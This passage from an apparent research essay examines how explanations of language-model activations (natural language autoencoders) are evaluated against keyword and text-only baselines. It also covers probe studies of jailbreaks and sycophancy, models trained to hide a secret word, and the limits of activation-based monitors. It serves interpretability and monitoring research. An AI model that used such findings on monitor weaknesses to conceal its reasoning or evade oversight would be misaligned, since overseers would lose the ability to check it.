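Bazzani and Mossing print an explanation that illustrates the difference. The source text announces a university event where the winner receives Cornell gift cards, and it breaks off just after saying that the Korean Language Program would like to "raise awareness of". The NLA's explanation gets the Korean language programme and the final phrase right, but it mentions UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, not Cornell. A source template would probably contain "Cornell", while an explanation template would probably contain "Loyola".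 If the explanation template scored nearly as well as the source template, it would mean that naming the wrong university does little harm to the reconstruction, perhaps because either name indicates an American campus.

The explanation template also has a useful mathematical property. Call the explanation $z$ and its template $g(z)$. Everything in the template comes from the explanation, so with ideal reconstructors the template cannot score higher:

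$$\mathrm{FVE}(z) - \mathrm{FVE}(g(z)) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,\mathbb{E}[h \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid g(z)]\,\big\|^2}{V} \;\ge\; 0$$

As before, $h$ is the activation and $V$ is the variance of the activations. The difference is the part of the score that depends on grammar, word order and all the words outside the template. If it is negative in practice, the reconstructor trained on explanations has not made full use of them. A template made from the source text can score higher than the explanation even when the reconstructor makes full use of the explanation, because the source text may contain words that the verbalizer left out.

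If a reconstructor does as well with the keywords alone as with the full explanation, a high FVE gives readers no reason to believe one explanation over another with the same keywords. For example, "the user is deceiving the model" and "the model is deceiving the user" have identical keywords.

The weights for an explanation template should come from a collection of explanations, not from ordinary documents. Terms such as "final token" and "expecting" are rare on the web but appear in most NLA explanations. Document frequencies from web text would give these terms high weights, and they would displace the words that distinguish one explanation from another.

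### Why the template needs its own reconstructor

A frozen reconstructor was trained only on explanations in its verbalizer's style, with several snippets full of genre labels, guesses and quotations. When its input is a bare list of nouns, part of its error comes from the unfamiliar format. A low template score could therefore mean that the keywords contain little information or that the reconstructor handles keyword lists poorly.

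The remedy is to train a second reconstructor on templates, starting from the same copy of the target model as the first and using the same activations and number of steps. Suppose the explanations score 0.70, and the templates score 0.20 with the frozen reconstructor but 0.50 with the retrained one. The 0.20 would suggest that most of the explanations' score requires more than keywords, but the 0.50 would show that keywords are enough for most of it. A high template score from the frozen reconstructor is informative without retraining, because the best possible reconstructor for templates would score at least as high.

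*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found a large effect of this kind in text classifiers. Its TF-IDF classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.987 on a broad test, but only 0.535 to 0.567 on a test of closely matched pairs. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) Much of this apparent weakness came from a lack of suitable training. When the training data included labelled pairs of this kind, keyword classifiers and a small text-embedding model reached 0.865 to 0.955 across four sets of pairs. Probes on activations then had no measurable advantage over them on the original pairs.

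TF-IDF classifiers also improve with more training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained one to recognise toxic messages. Its AUROC was 0.668 with 25 labelled examples, 0.836 with 500 and 0.904 with all of the roughly 5,000 available. A control trained on only a small sample will make the explanations look better than they are.

It is harder to match the template to the explanations in length. Bazzani and Mossing allow their verbalizer 150 tokens, while a template with three keywords needs about ten. A longer list closes the gap, but a hundred keywords from a short passage would include most of its vocabulary, so the template would no longer test "a few topical words". The sensible solution is to report the score for several numbers of keywords $k$, including one that makes the template as long as the average explanation.

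During reinforcement learning, the verbalizer adapts its wording to what helps its reconstructor, while a formula chooses the template's words without regard to any reconstructor. Training a fresh reconstructor on the finished explanations equalises the training of the two reconstructors, but the verbalizer keeps the advantage of its own training. Arguably it should, since that training is how an NLA learns to put information into text.

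### From a constant sentence to a written summary

Keywords are one of several texts that can stand in for an explanation. The input text fully determines the activation, and the reconstructor is a truncated copy of the target model, so it could in principle compute the activation without error if given the complete input exactly as the target received it. Text baselines therefore range from an FVE of 0, for a fixed sentence, to 1, for the complete input.

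The constant sentence is mainly a check on the code. A retrained reconstructor should learn to return the mean activation $\bar h$ and score 0. A frozen reconstructor returns some fixed vector $c$ and scores $-\|c - \bar h\|^2 / V$, which cannot be positive. A topic label can score up to $\beta$, the share of the variance that lies between topics, as defined in the previous section. Keywords should usually score higher than a topic label because they divide the texts more finely.

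The table combines these expected values with measurements from two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B come from small, informal experiments.

| Text given to the reconstructor | Main content | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Constant sentence | Nothing specific to the activation | 0 if retrained, 0 or below if frozen |
| Topic label | The topic | At most the share of variance between topics |
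| TF-IDF keywords | Distinctive words without their order | No measurement yet |
| Last 12 tokens | Exact recent wording | 0.64 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Last 64 tokens | Exact wording of the last few sentences | 0.81 (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Summary by Claude, written from the text | Topic, style and how the text ends | 0.61 (Qwen2.5-7B) |

The order of the rows isn't a ranking. Keywords can come from anywhere in a long text, but they don't preserve its wording. The last 12 tokens do, though they may not include the subject. The values for the two models aren't directly comparable, because the training data also differed.

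The result for 12 tokens comes from a variant of the NLA that Bazzani and Mossing built to use more context. Its verbalizer receives the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, and its reconstructor rebuilds only the last activation. The explanations contained long quotations, with an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens copied exactly from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. Bazzani and Mossing therefore trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens, without an explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents, while the full NLA reached about 0.8.

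A quotation that interprets nothing can therefore achieve four fifths of this NLA's score. But the explanations must also convey something that the quotation lacks. With ideal reconstructors, using both texts would give a score of at least 0.80, so the explanation adds at least 0.16 to the quotation's 0.64, which is 44 percent of the variance that the last 12 tokens leave unexplained. The calculation doesn't show whether the explanation adds insight into the model or only the subject of the document, which the last 12 tokens often omit.

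Bazzani and Mossing recognise that quoting could let the NLA transmit much of the activation without describing it in a way a reader could use. They don't consider this a major problem at present, because the variant did about as well as the others on most of their question tests and better at dating old prose. This is a reasonable judgement about usefulness, but it doesn't make the FVE of 0.8 a valid measure of how much the NLA explains.

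The 64-token experiment went further by training an NLA to quote the text. Its warm start used the last 64 tokens of each text in place of Claude's summaries. After this stage, the reconstructor scored 0.81 when given the exact tokens, while an ordinary NLA's reconstructor scored 0.61 when given Claude's summaries. But the verbalizer was very bad at recovering the tokens from a single activation, whereas the ordinary NLA's verbalizer was better at producing summaries. With the verbalizer and reconstructor combined, the quoting NLA scored only 0.19, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary NLA.

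Reinforcement learning then raised the quoting NLA's score to 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary NLA. The quoting NLA's outputs imitate the original passages more than they quote them. For a passage about paleo recipes, it invented a passage about a paleo cookbook that ended on the correct last token. For a speech from Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, it produced a solemn passage about friendship, which matched the tone but not the theme. The experimenter described this as a quick test and did not know whether the gap of 0.03 was meaningful.

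Invented passages in the style of the original can therefore score almost the same FVE as statements about the original. This is a problem for FVE, and it also limits what any text baseline can show. Exact quotation scores 0.81, higher than the ordinary NLA's 0.70, but it requires access to the text. A verbalizer given one activation could not reproduce the quotation even if trained to, so an NLA that scores below 0.81 may not have missed anything it could have recovered.

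### Keywords against probes

Researchers who train probes have used TF-IDF baselines for some time, and their results show what to expect from the control. In these studies, a simple classifier reads the TF-IDF weights directly, so there is no template or reconstructor. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) ran this control alongside a shuffle on the task of recognising ten emotions in text:

| Method | Accuracy |
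|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the initial word embeddings | 54.5% |
| TF-IDF classifier | 54.6% |
| Best probe on a later layer | 63.6% |

The best probe scores 53 points higher than the shuffled-label baseline and nine points higher than TF-IDF. Only the second gain is relevant to a claim that the model encodes information about emotion beyond the vocabulary. The probe on the initial embeddings, which represent each word before the model has processed its context, scores almost exactly the same as TF-IDF, so the words alone seem to be enough to score about 55 percent on this task.

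*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats the strongest baseline that has no access to the activations, and it reports the difference for the probe's best layer. Picking the best layer can favour the probe, because it gets one attempt per layer and the baseline gets only one in total. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer on the training data. The baseline should be chosen just as carefully. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tried several classifiers based on word statistics and used the best of them, which still did significantly worse than the probe.

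The comparison by Lee and Kondor is the most detailed. They trained probes for several safety-related concepts on the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B and transferred them to other models without using any labels there. Their TF-IDF classifier used up to 10,000 words and word pairs from the raw text. The table gives the AUROC for each:

| Concept | TF-IDF | Probe on its original model | Transferred to Qwen-3B | Transferred to Mistral |
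|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 |
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 |
| Moderation | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 |

For jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), word counts outperform the probe even when the probe is used on its own model. For sentiment, the probe does much better. Lee and Kondor attribute this to phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine. Their classifier also counted word pairs, so it could have learned "not bad", but it would still miss sarcasm and negation across a longer distance.

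Lee and Kondor then made the test harder for keyword methods. First, they removed every test example that contained any of the 50 most predictive words. On toxicity, TF-IDF fell from 0.904 to 0.751, while the probe transferred to Qwen-3B rose slightly, from 0.951 to 0.969. They could not compute a result for jailbreaking because every positive example contained at least one of the 50 words. The second test balanced the vocabulary of positive and negative examples. On toxicity, TF-IDF fell to 0.706 and the probe to 0.852. On jailbreaking, TF-IDF still scored higher than the probe, at 0.828 against 0.778.

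Lee and Kondor conclude that TF-IDF owes its good results partly to vocabulary that the training and test sets share. This is convincing for toxicity, but removing the words the classifier relies on most is bound to lower its performance, so the size of that drop is weak evidence by itself. They also emphasise that the transferred probe needs no labels, but this is true only for the new model, since the original probe was also trained on labelled texts.

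The choice of test texts would matter just as much for an NLA. A template, like a topic label, should score better on a varied collection than on a uniform one, where the distinctive words may be names and other details that reveal little about what the model is computing. A single template score for "web text" doesn't show this difference, so it makes sense to also report a score for matched texts.

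The source of the keywords also matters. *Why2Speak* studies models that decide whether to speak up or stay silent. Probes for the decision beat TF-IDF on the input text modestly before the model reasons about a case and substantially afterwards, and the paper infers that the decision becomes represented during the reasoning. But the baseline used only the input, while the later activations also reflect the reasoning written by then. If that reasoning states the decision, a keyword classifier given it might do just as well. Similarly, when an NLA is applied in the middle of an answer, the source template should also draw keywords from the answer up to the token being explained.

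### Beating the template, and losing to it

An explanation that beats a keyword template conveys something the keywords don't. That information isn't necessarily privileged, meaning available from the model's internal state but not from its input or output. The explanation could instead convey word order, tone, the structure of a list or the subject of a verb, which a template omits but which are visible in the text.

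*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses probes to detect sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with the user. A TF-IDF classifier that read the same answers scored 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC below the probes for Gemma-3-12B and 0.03 to 0.08 below them for Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma, the paper acknowledges that the probe may rely partly on surface features. For Llama, it concludes that the activations must contain at least some structure "not recoverable from text alone". The experiment supports only the weaker claim that this structure is not recoverable from weighted word counts. A capable language model might close even the 0.08 gap using only the text of the answers.

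Losing to the template is also inconclusive, because FVE measures how much variance an explanation accounts for, which has little to do with how much a reader would care about it. Suppose a model's suspicion that it is being tested accounts for 1 percent of the variance in its activations. An explanation that correctly reported only this suspicion could score no more than about 0.01, and nearly any list of topical words would beat it. Someone auditing the model would still much prefer the explanation. Researchers should therefore run the same question tests on the template as on the explanations, with the same reader and the same questions.

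Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, did almost exactly this for a different kind of explanation. They trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of medical texts, where one vector represents a whole passage or query, and described each feature in three ways. The first was a set of snippets: the five passages and five queries that activated the feature most strongly, plus two passages that didn't activate it. The second was a list of keywords, chosen by averaging TF-IDF weights over the ten strongest texts. For the third, a language model read the snippets and wrote a short label, a description and up to ten keywords.

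For one feature, the TF-IDF keywords were "bone", "osteomyelitis", "cells", "bone grafts" and "recognised". The language model described the feature as reacting to texts about bone tissue, bone regeneration, bone remodelling and bone cells. The keyword "recognised" is clearly noise, and the written description reads better. Bouchacourt and Brison then gave each description to a medical language model with 4 billion parameters, which had to predict whether the feature would be active on a new text. They scored each description by the correlation between the model's predictions and the feature's actual activity.

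On new texts from the collection used for training, keywords scored 0.439, written descriptions 0.440 and snippets 0.308. Across three embedding models and six collections, the written descriptions scored higher than the keywords in 15 of 18 comparisons, but never by more than 0.048. The keywords scored higher in two, and one was a tie. The written descriptions also include keywords, so the full sentences added very little for this reader. Language models agreed with one another somewhat more when they read the written descriptions than when they read the keywords.

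Snippets scored lower than TF-IDF keywords on every collection with all three embedding models, even though they contained nearly all the material from which the keywords came. The low scores were due to a small model making poor use of that information rather than to a lack of content. The same could happen to an NLA explanation whose one important statement is surrounded by four snippets of loose association.

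It is unclear how far the near tie between keywords and descriptions carries over to NLAs. A few nouns can describe a feature that responds to texts about bones well, because its meaning is topical. An NLA explanation may instead be that the model is planning a rhyme or doubts the user's honesty, which a list of nouns expresses badly. If templates also matched explanations on questions about claims like these, it would be hard to argue that the explanations' full sentences contributed anything to the reader's answers.

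## What a reader can learn from the text without the activation

A keyword template is a deliberately poor substitute for an explanation. The text-only control uses the richest substitute available, which is the complete input that the target model read. A language model answers the question from that input, without seeing the activation or any explanation of the activation.

Researchers run the control in two ways. Some compare a reader that has only the explanation with a reader that has only the text. Others give both readers the text and only one of them the explanation, and call the difference in score the uplift. An ideal reader could ignore an unhelpful explanation, so its uplift should be zero or positive. The difference between the explanation-only and text-only scores can be negative even for an ideal reader, because one activation holds only part of a long conversation. In both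 designs, the expected score depends on the questions and on how capable the reader is, so no formula gives it.

### Where a correct answer can come from

Suppose the target model is given a sentence about a woman called Alice, and a researcher asks the verbalizer which country she comes from. The input may mention the country. If it doesn't, the target may have learned her country in training and recalled it while processing the input. Or the activation may convey only her name, and the verbalizer supplies the country from its own training. The researcher wants to find out what the target has learned, but if both models have learned the same facts, the answer will be the same whichever of them supplied it. This is usually the case with NLAs, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target.

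The example comes from *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026), which defines information as privileged if you can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not through black-box access, such as prompting the model. A stricter definition also requires that the information is missing from the input text.

Taken literally, the stricter version means that no information is privileged, because a reader who knew the model's weights could compute the activation from the text. In practice, information is privileged relative to a particular reader, so the quality of the text-only control depends on which reader the researchers choose.

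### A benchmark that needs no activations

Li and colleagues tested two older ways of turning activations into text. Patchscopes, which requires no training, inserts one token's activation into a language model as it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is", then lets the model continue the text. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations and gives it the activations of all the input tokens at one layer.

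The questions came from a benchmark that earlier work had used to show that such methods succeed. Each asked for a fact about something in the input, such as a country's currency. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens. For the control, the same language model received the input and the question as ordinary text.

| Question | Llama 3, LIT | Llama 3, text only | Ministral, LIT | Ministral, text only |
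|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Food of a country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Maker of a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes averaged only 0.38 with Llama 3 and 0.27 with Ministral. With Llama 3, LIT did beat the control significantly on both questions about athletes, but this could be due to answer style. LIT is trained to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before it gets to the answer.

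LIT never saw the input text, so it could only have learned which country or athlete the question was about from the activations. The tie therefore doesn't mean that LIT ignored them, but it does mean that these questions can't show whether a verbalizer reports what the target recalled or recognises the subject and recalls the fact from its own knowledge.

The second explanation works only if the activations convey the input well enough. To check this, Li and colleagues trained separate models on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct the input text from activations. They then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama 3, which answered the questions without any activations. When the text was reconstructed from the activations of all tokens, Llama 3 averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. Reconstructions from a single activation were worse, and Llama 3 averaged about 0.31 with the better of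 the two reconstruction models, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes.

Patchscopes had an advantage in that comparison because the researchers inserted each activation at every layer in turn and counted the question as solved if any output was right. With only one attempt, Patchscopes averaged about 0.10. When both methods used a single layer, LIT scored 0.68 on athletes' positions and the reconstructed text scored at most 0.58, so the paper's claim that reconstruction always wins in that setting isn't quite true.

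The reconstruction experiment shows only that a verbalizer could have answered by recovering the input. It is also a weaker objection to an NLA, which reads one activation, than to LIT, which reads all of them. The quoting experiment in the previous section showed that an NLA's verbalizer recovers exact wording from one activation very poorly.

### Giving the two models different knowledge

Using a verbalizer from another model family is the most direct way to test whether an answer contains the target model's knowledge or the verbalizer's. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama 3's activations, but it scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six questions, too low to be useful. They therefore used a verbalizer from the target's own family and changed the target's knowledge instead.

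They invented a set of people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They trained the target on biographies of these people and interviews with them, while the verbalizer never saw any of this material. The data came in three versions. In PersonaQA, the facts match the stereotypes that a name suggests. PersonaQA-Shuffled reassigns the same facts at random, so a person's name no longer helps with guessing. In PersonaQA-Fantasy, both the names and the facts are made up. The table gives the average accuracy over the six facts with Llama 3:

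| Data | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| PersonaQA-Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| PersonaQA-Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For the home country, LIT scored 0.72 on the first version, twice the text-only control's 0.36, but only 0.03 after the shuffle. Without the shuffled version, the first score would have looked like good evidence that LIT can read the target's knowledge. When LIT read the activations of the target trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the ones this target had learned, so it was evidently guessing from the names. Patchscopes still scored 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games after the shuffle. Li and colleagues attribute this to luck, since Patchscopes gets one attempt per layer and there are few common sports and games.

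The zeros for the fantasy version are harder to interpret. A verbalizer is unlikely to produce the name of a made-up dish unless the activation encodes that name almost explicitly. The facts may also have been hard to extract from the activations by any method. On a larger fantasy dataset with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, while random guessing would score 0.10 or a little more.

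A reversed experiment is more convincing. Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on the fantasy data and had it read the activations of an ordinary Llama 3, which had not been trained on that data. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, or at most what guessing among the known answers would earn. LIT scored 0.27 on average and Patchscopes 0.37. The scores were almost the same, at 0.24 and 0.35, when the target model had also been trained on the data.

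All of this concerns 8-billion-parameter models and methods other than the NLA. An NLA is rewarded for reconstructing the activation, so a wrong guess about a person could lower its reward if the target's knowledge affects the activation. But the reward doesn't stop the verbalizer from adding facts it knows, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* acknowledges that its experiments can't separate the verbalizer's knowledge from the target's. Li and colleagues suggest using inputs that the two models answer differently. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when given the target's activation, that answer probably came from the activation.

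### What the transcript settles

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also contains a general argument about when access to activations can help at all. Let $\pi$ be one run of the monitored model, including its weights, its input and all its computations, and let $A(\pi)$ be the set of claims that are true of that run. A monitor reads some part of the run, $X(\pi)$, such as the transcript or an activation. If it observes $x$, the claims that this observation settles are

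$$A_X(x) = \bigcap\,\{A(\pi') : X(\pi') = x\}$$

From the text alone, a reader can establish only claims that are true of every run with the same transcript. "The user asks about trademark law" is such a claim, because the user's question is in the transcript. "The model intends to mislead the user" may be true of some of those runs and false of others, in which case the transcript isn't enough to establish it.

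Now suppose a second monitor reads both the transcript and the activations. Fewer runs are consistent with this input, so it can settle every claim that the transcript settles, and perhaps some more. The first monitor can already judge the claims that the transcript settles, so the second can do better only on the rest. A benchmark made up entirely of claims about the text therefore cannot show an advantage for activations, even if there is one.

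The argument holds only if the second monitor also reads the transcript. A monitor with only activations can do worse on claims about the text than one that reads the transcript, because an activation may not preserve every detail. These limits apply to the paper's experiments, covered in the next section. All the false claims in them contradict the conversation, and the paper notes that a monitor that reads only the transcript has not yet been run.

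The argument is valid, but it assumes ideal readers. A real reader can miss something that the text settles, and an explanation that points it out will then help. The argument also treats claims as either settled or open, while most questions of interest are in between. A blog post rarely proves its author's age, but it makes some ages much more likely than others, so a good reader can guess the age fairly well.

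### Predicting what an edit would change

Some questions about a model's behaviour remain open even after a careful reading of the transcript. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of such questions with a pipeline called CHIVE. The pipeline samples 30 responses to each prompt from a target model, and another model picks out unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

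In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output range in 26 of 30 explanations of a function called randomNum(max, min). When the investigator renamed the two parameters to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30. In the test, a predictor judges whether a given edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15, to keep the labels clear.

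Every predictor saw the transcript. Some could also query one of three tools up to five times: an NLA, a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer free-form questions about activations. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
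|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors. With Opus 4.8, changing the number of queries or of token positions per query changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. On short transcripts, giving the predictor the NLA's explanation of every token didn't help either. Gemini scored 0.139 lower when it read the NLA text, which shows that real readers can fall well short of an ideal reader, who would ignore text that didn't help.

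Transcript-only predictors scored about 0.81, which leaves room for improvement, although nobody knows how much is achievable. The explanations probably add little to the transcript because they rarely address the question. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, an explanation stated the causal link in only three. Vaguer supporting clues appeared for 47 percent of these claims and for 30 percent of the claims where the edit had no effect. The clues alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript on the same claims. Adding the clues to the transcript raised the AUROC by 0.001.

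The NLA did change Opus 4.8's predictions in individual cases. In one, Gemma had described a piece of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization, and Opus at first predicted that this error would disappear if the code appeared on its own. The NLA's explanations mentioned preventing optimization at every token but never mentioned decompilers. From this, Opus correctly concluded that Gemma had memorized an association between the code and preventing optimization.

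In another case, Gemma used the name of a Twitch channel, "xqc", that the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA described famous streamers, and the predictor dropped the correct explanation, even though it was visible in the prompt. Overall, most changed predictions moved toward "the edit has no effect". Accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on claims where the edit had an effect and rose from 74 to 81 percent on the other claims.

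Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations contain too little information about cause and effect or current tools fail to extract it. Bazzani and Mossing lean toward the first explanation because they saw a similar outcome in one of their own tests, which uses NLA text to judge whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Neither their changes to the NLA nor training beyond the first 100 rounds improved the result.

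NLAs might still be useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with a text-only control. They described four odd behaviours from the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, left out the causes the NLA had pointed to, and asked each model for its five best guesses at the cause. For every behaviour, both models included the NLA's cause in their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. A list of three guesses also doesn't show which one is right, although the CHIVE results give little reason to think an NLA does.

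### Secrets that are not in the text

Activations have helped most with models that researchers trained to hide something, such as the Taboo models from the section on shuffled activations. A reader of the neutral prompts could only have guessed the secret word, because the transcript doesn't reveal it. This is therefore a case where, by the argument above, activations can be more informative than the text.

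*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used a stronger baseline than the text alone. Agents based on GPT-5 tried to identify what a model had been fine-tuned for. Some could only talk to the model, while others also saw results derived from the difference between its activations before and after fine-tuning. A language model, given the correct answer, graded the agents' reports. Access to the activation results raised the grades more than anything else, including more conversations with the model.

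Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible reason why their own results differ. Narrow fine-tuning leaves a concept in the activations that is absent from the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever doesn't fit the prompt. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually some feature of the prompt, such as a parameter name. The NLA's explanation may well include this feature, but it also includes many others. Success with planted secrets is therefore good evidence that verbalizers can convey privileged information, but weak evidence that they do so when they explain ordinary behaviour.

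Karvonen and colleagues also looked for privileged information without using a verbalizer. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits. Each model trained on 23,944 examples about itself and, in a separate run, on 23,944 examples about the other model. A model that could draw on its own internal state should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after the same training, but neither model did. Earlier studies of this kind disagree, and the researchers suggest that an advantage might appear only with more training data.

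### Hidden knowledge or a weak reader

The best case for NLAs on ordinary text comes from Bazzani and Mossing, who looked for information that Qwen3-8B picks up while reading but cannot reliably report. They used 901 blog posts by authors in three age groups, 996 prose excerpts from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and 849 English essays by writers with nine different first languages. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer. Qwen3-8B then guessed the author's age group, the period or the first language, once from the document and once from the NLA's explanations of it. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question they tried, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the explanations than with the document.

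The same model read both texts, so the gain can't come from a more capable reader. With 32 phrasings, the wording of one question is also unlikely to be responsible for the result. Bazzani and Mossing conclude that the model has latent knowledge of these attributes. On this view, recognising eighteenth-century prose helps Qwen3-8B predict the next word, but its training as an assistant never taught it to report when a text was written.

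However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the documents alone. The information therefore isn't privileged in the strict sense, because it was in the text and Qwen3-8B was too weak a reader to use it. It comes closer to meeting Li and colleagues' definition, since 32 ways of prompting Qwen3-8B failed to get it from the model reliably.

Qwen3-8B may encode information that it cannot report, so its weakness as a reader is compatible with hidden knowledge. It is harder to tell whether the target or the verbalizer worked out the answer. Before reinforcement learning, Bazzani and Mossing's verbalizer trained on descriptions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written for five positions in each of 100,000 web documents. It may have learned from this much stronger model how to date a text from its style. Li and colleagues' reversed experiment shows that a verbalizer with extra knowledge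 will use it.

The comparison was also uneven in quantity. The reader got 32 to 64 descriptions of every document, eight for each of four to eight positions, so errors in single descriptions could cancel out. But the scores on all three attributes rose steeply in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, which used no further descriptions from Sonnet, so the warm start is unlikely to fully account for the scores.

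A fairer control would be another copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the same descriptions, but given the text as input instead of the activation. It would write as many descriptions per document as the NLA, and the same reader would answer from them. If the reader did equally well with these descriptions, the gain would be due to the training and the number of samples, and an auditor could get it without activations. If the reader still did better with the NLA's explanations, the case for latent knowledge would be much stronger.

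For Qwen3-8B, a stronger model was available to show that the text contained the evidence. Bazzani and Mossing point out that their three attributes would not work as a test of Opus 4.8, which can report them from the text, and that auditors of such a model would have to find attributes it cannot report. If no stronger model exists, a win for the explanations could still mean that the text contains the answer but no current model can find it.

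## Telling a true explanation from one that is wrong in a detail

In the shuffled-activation control, the wrong explanation is usually wrong about everything. If the activation comes from a question about trademark law and the wrong explanation describes a recipe for banana bread, one correct word is enough to tell the true explanation from the wrong one. Auditors rarely face such an easy choice, because the explanations they compare often mention the same people and subject.

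A hard negative is a wrong explanation that closely resembles the right one but differs in a detail that matters. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" contain the same five words, so a keyword template would be identical for both, even though the lender is different.

Researchers can build hard negatives by finding two similar texts and using the explanation of one as the wrong explanation of the other. The verbalizer generated both explanations, but the texts may differ in more ways than intended. Researchers can instead edit a single claim in one explanation, which controls exactly what differs but produces a wrong explanation that the verbalizer didn't generate.

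### Asking a reader who lent the book

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for similar texts in 12 classification datasets with 112 texts each. Within each dataset, they paired texts that shared vocabulary and wrote a question that the two texts answer differently. This gave 658 pairs. A language model, the judge, then chose between the two answers after reading only an explanation. The researchers call their score the hard-negative separation:

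$$\text{separation} = \ln \frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y \mid z_{\text{hard}})}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer $y$, $z_{\text{matched}}$ is the explanation of the text itself, and $z_{\text{hard}}$ is the explanation of its partner. The separation is in nats because the logarithm is natural. If the judge gives "Alice" a probability of 0.8 after reading the right explanation and 0.2 after reading the other one, the separation is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. If the explanations mention only that someone lent a book, the judge gives 0.5 both times and the separation is 0.

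The researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, all open models. The separation was roughly 0.6 to 1.1 nats after the warm start and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 within the first few hundred rounds of reinforcement learning. Assuming the judge is equally confident about both texts in a pair, its probability for the right answer rose from 0.65–0.75 to 0.77–0.92. The explanations therefore came to convey more of what distinguishes similar texts.

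A large separation could also mean that the wrong explanation misleads the judge more, so the researchers split it into two parts, using the judge's answer without any explanation as the dividing point:

$$\ln \frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y \mid z_{\text{hard}})} = \underbrace{\ln \frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y \mid \text{none})}}_{\text{gain}} + \underbrace{\ln \frac{p(y \mid \text{none})}{p(y \mid z_{\text{hard}})}}_{\text{penalty}}$$

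The gain rose from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49 nats, and the penalty rose from 0.44–0.83 to 0.91–1.86. Most of the separation came from the penalty, partly because the scores are logarithmic. In the example with Alice, the judge is equally confident both times, but the gain is 0.47 and the penalty is 0.92. If the judge starts at a probability of 0.5, the gain can be at most ln 2 (about 0.69), while the penalty has no upper limit.

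A bigger concern is that many pairs are probably much less alike than the two sentences about Alice and Bob, because each text had only 111 possible partners and nearly every text ended up in a pair. Some of the separation may still come from differences in topic.

### More information and more false claims

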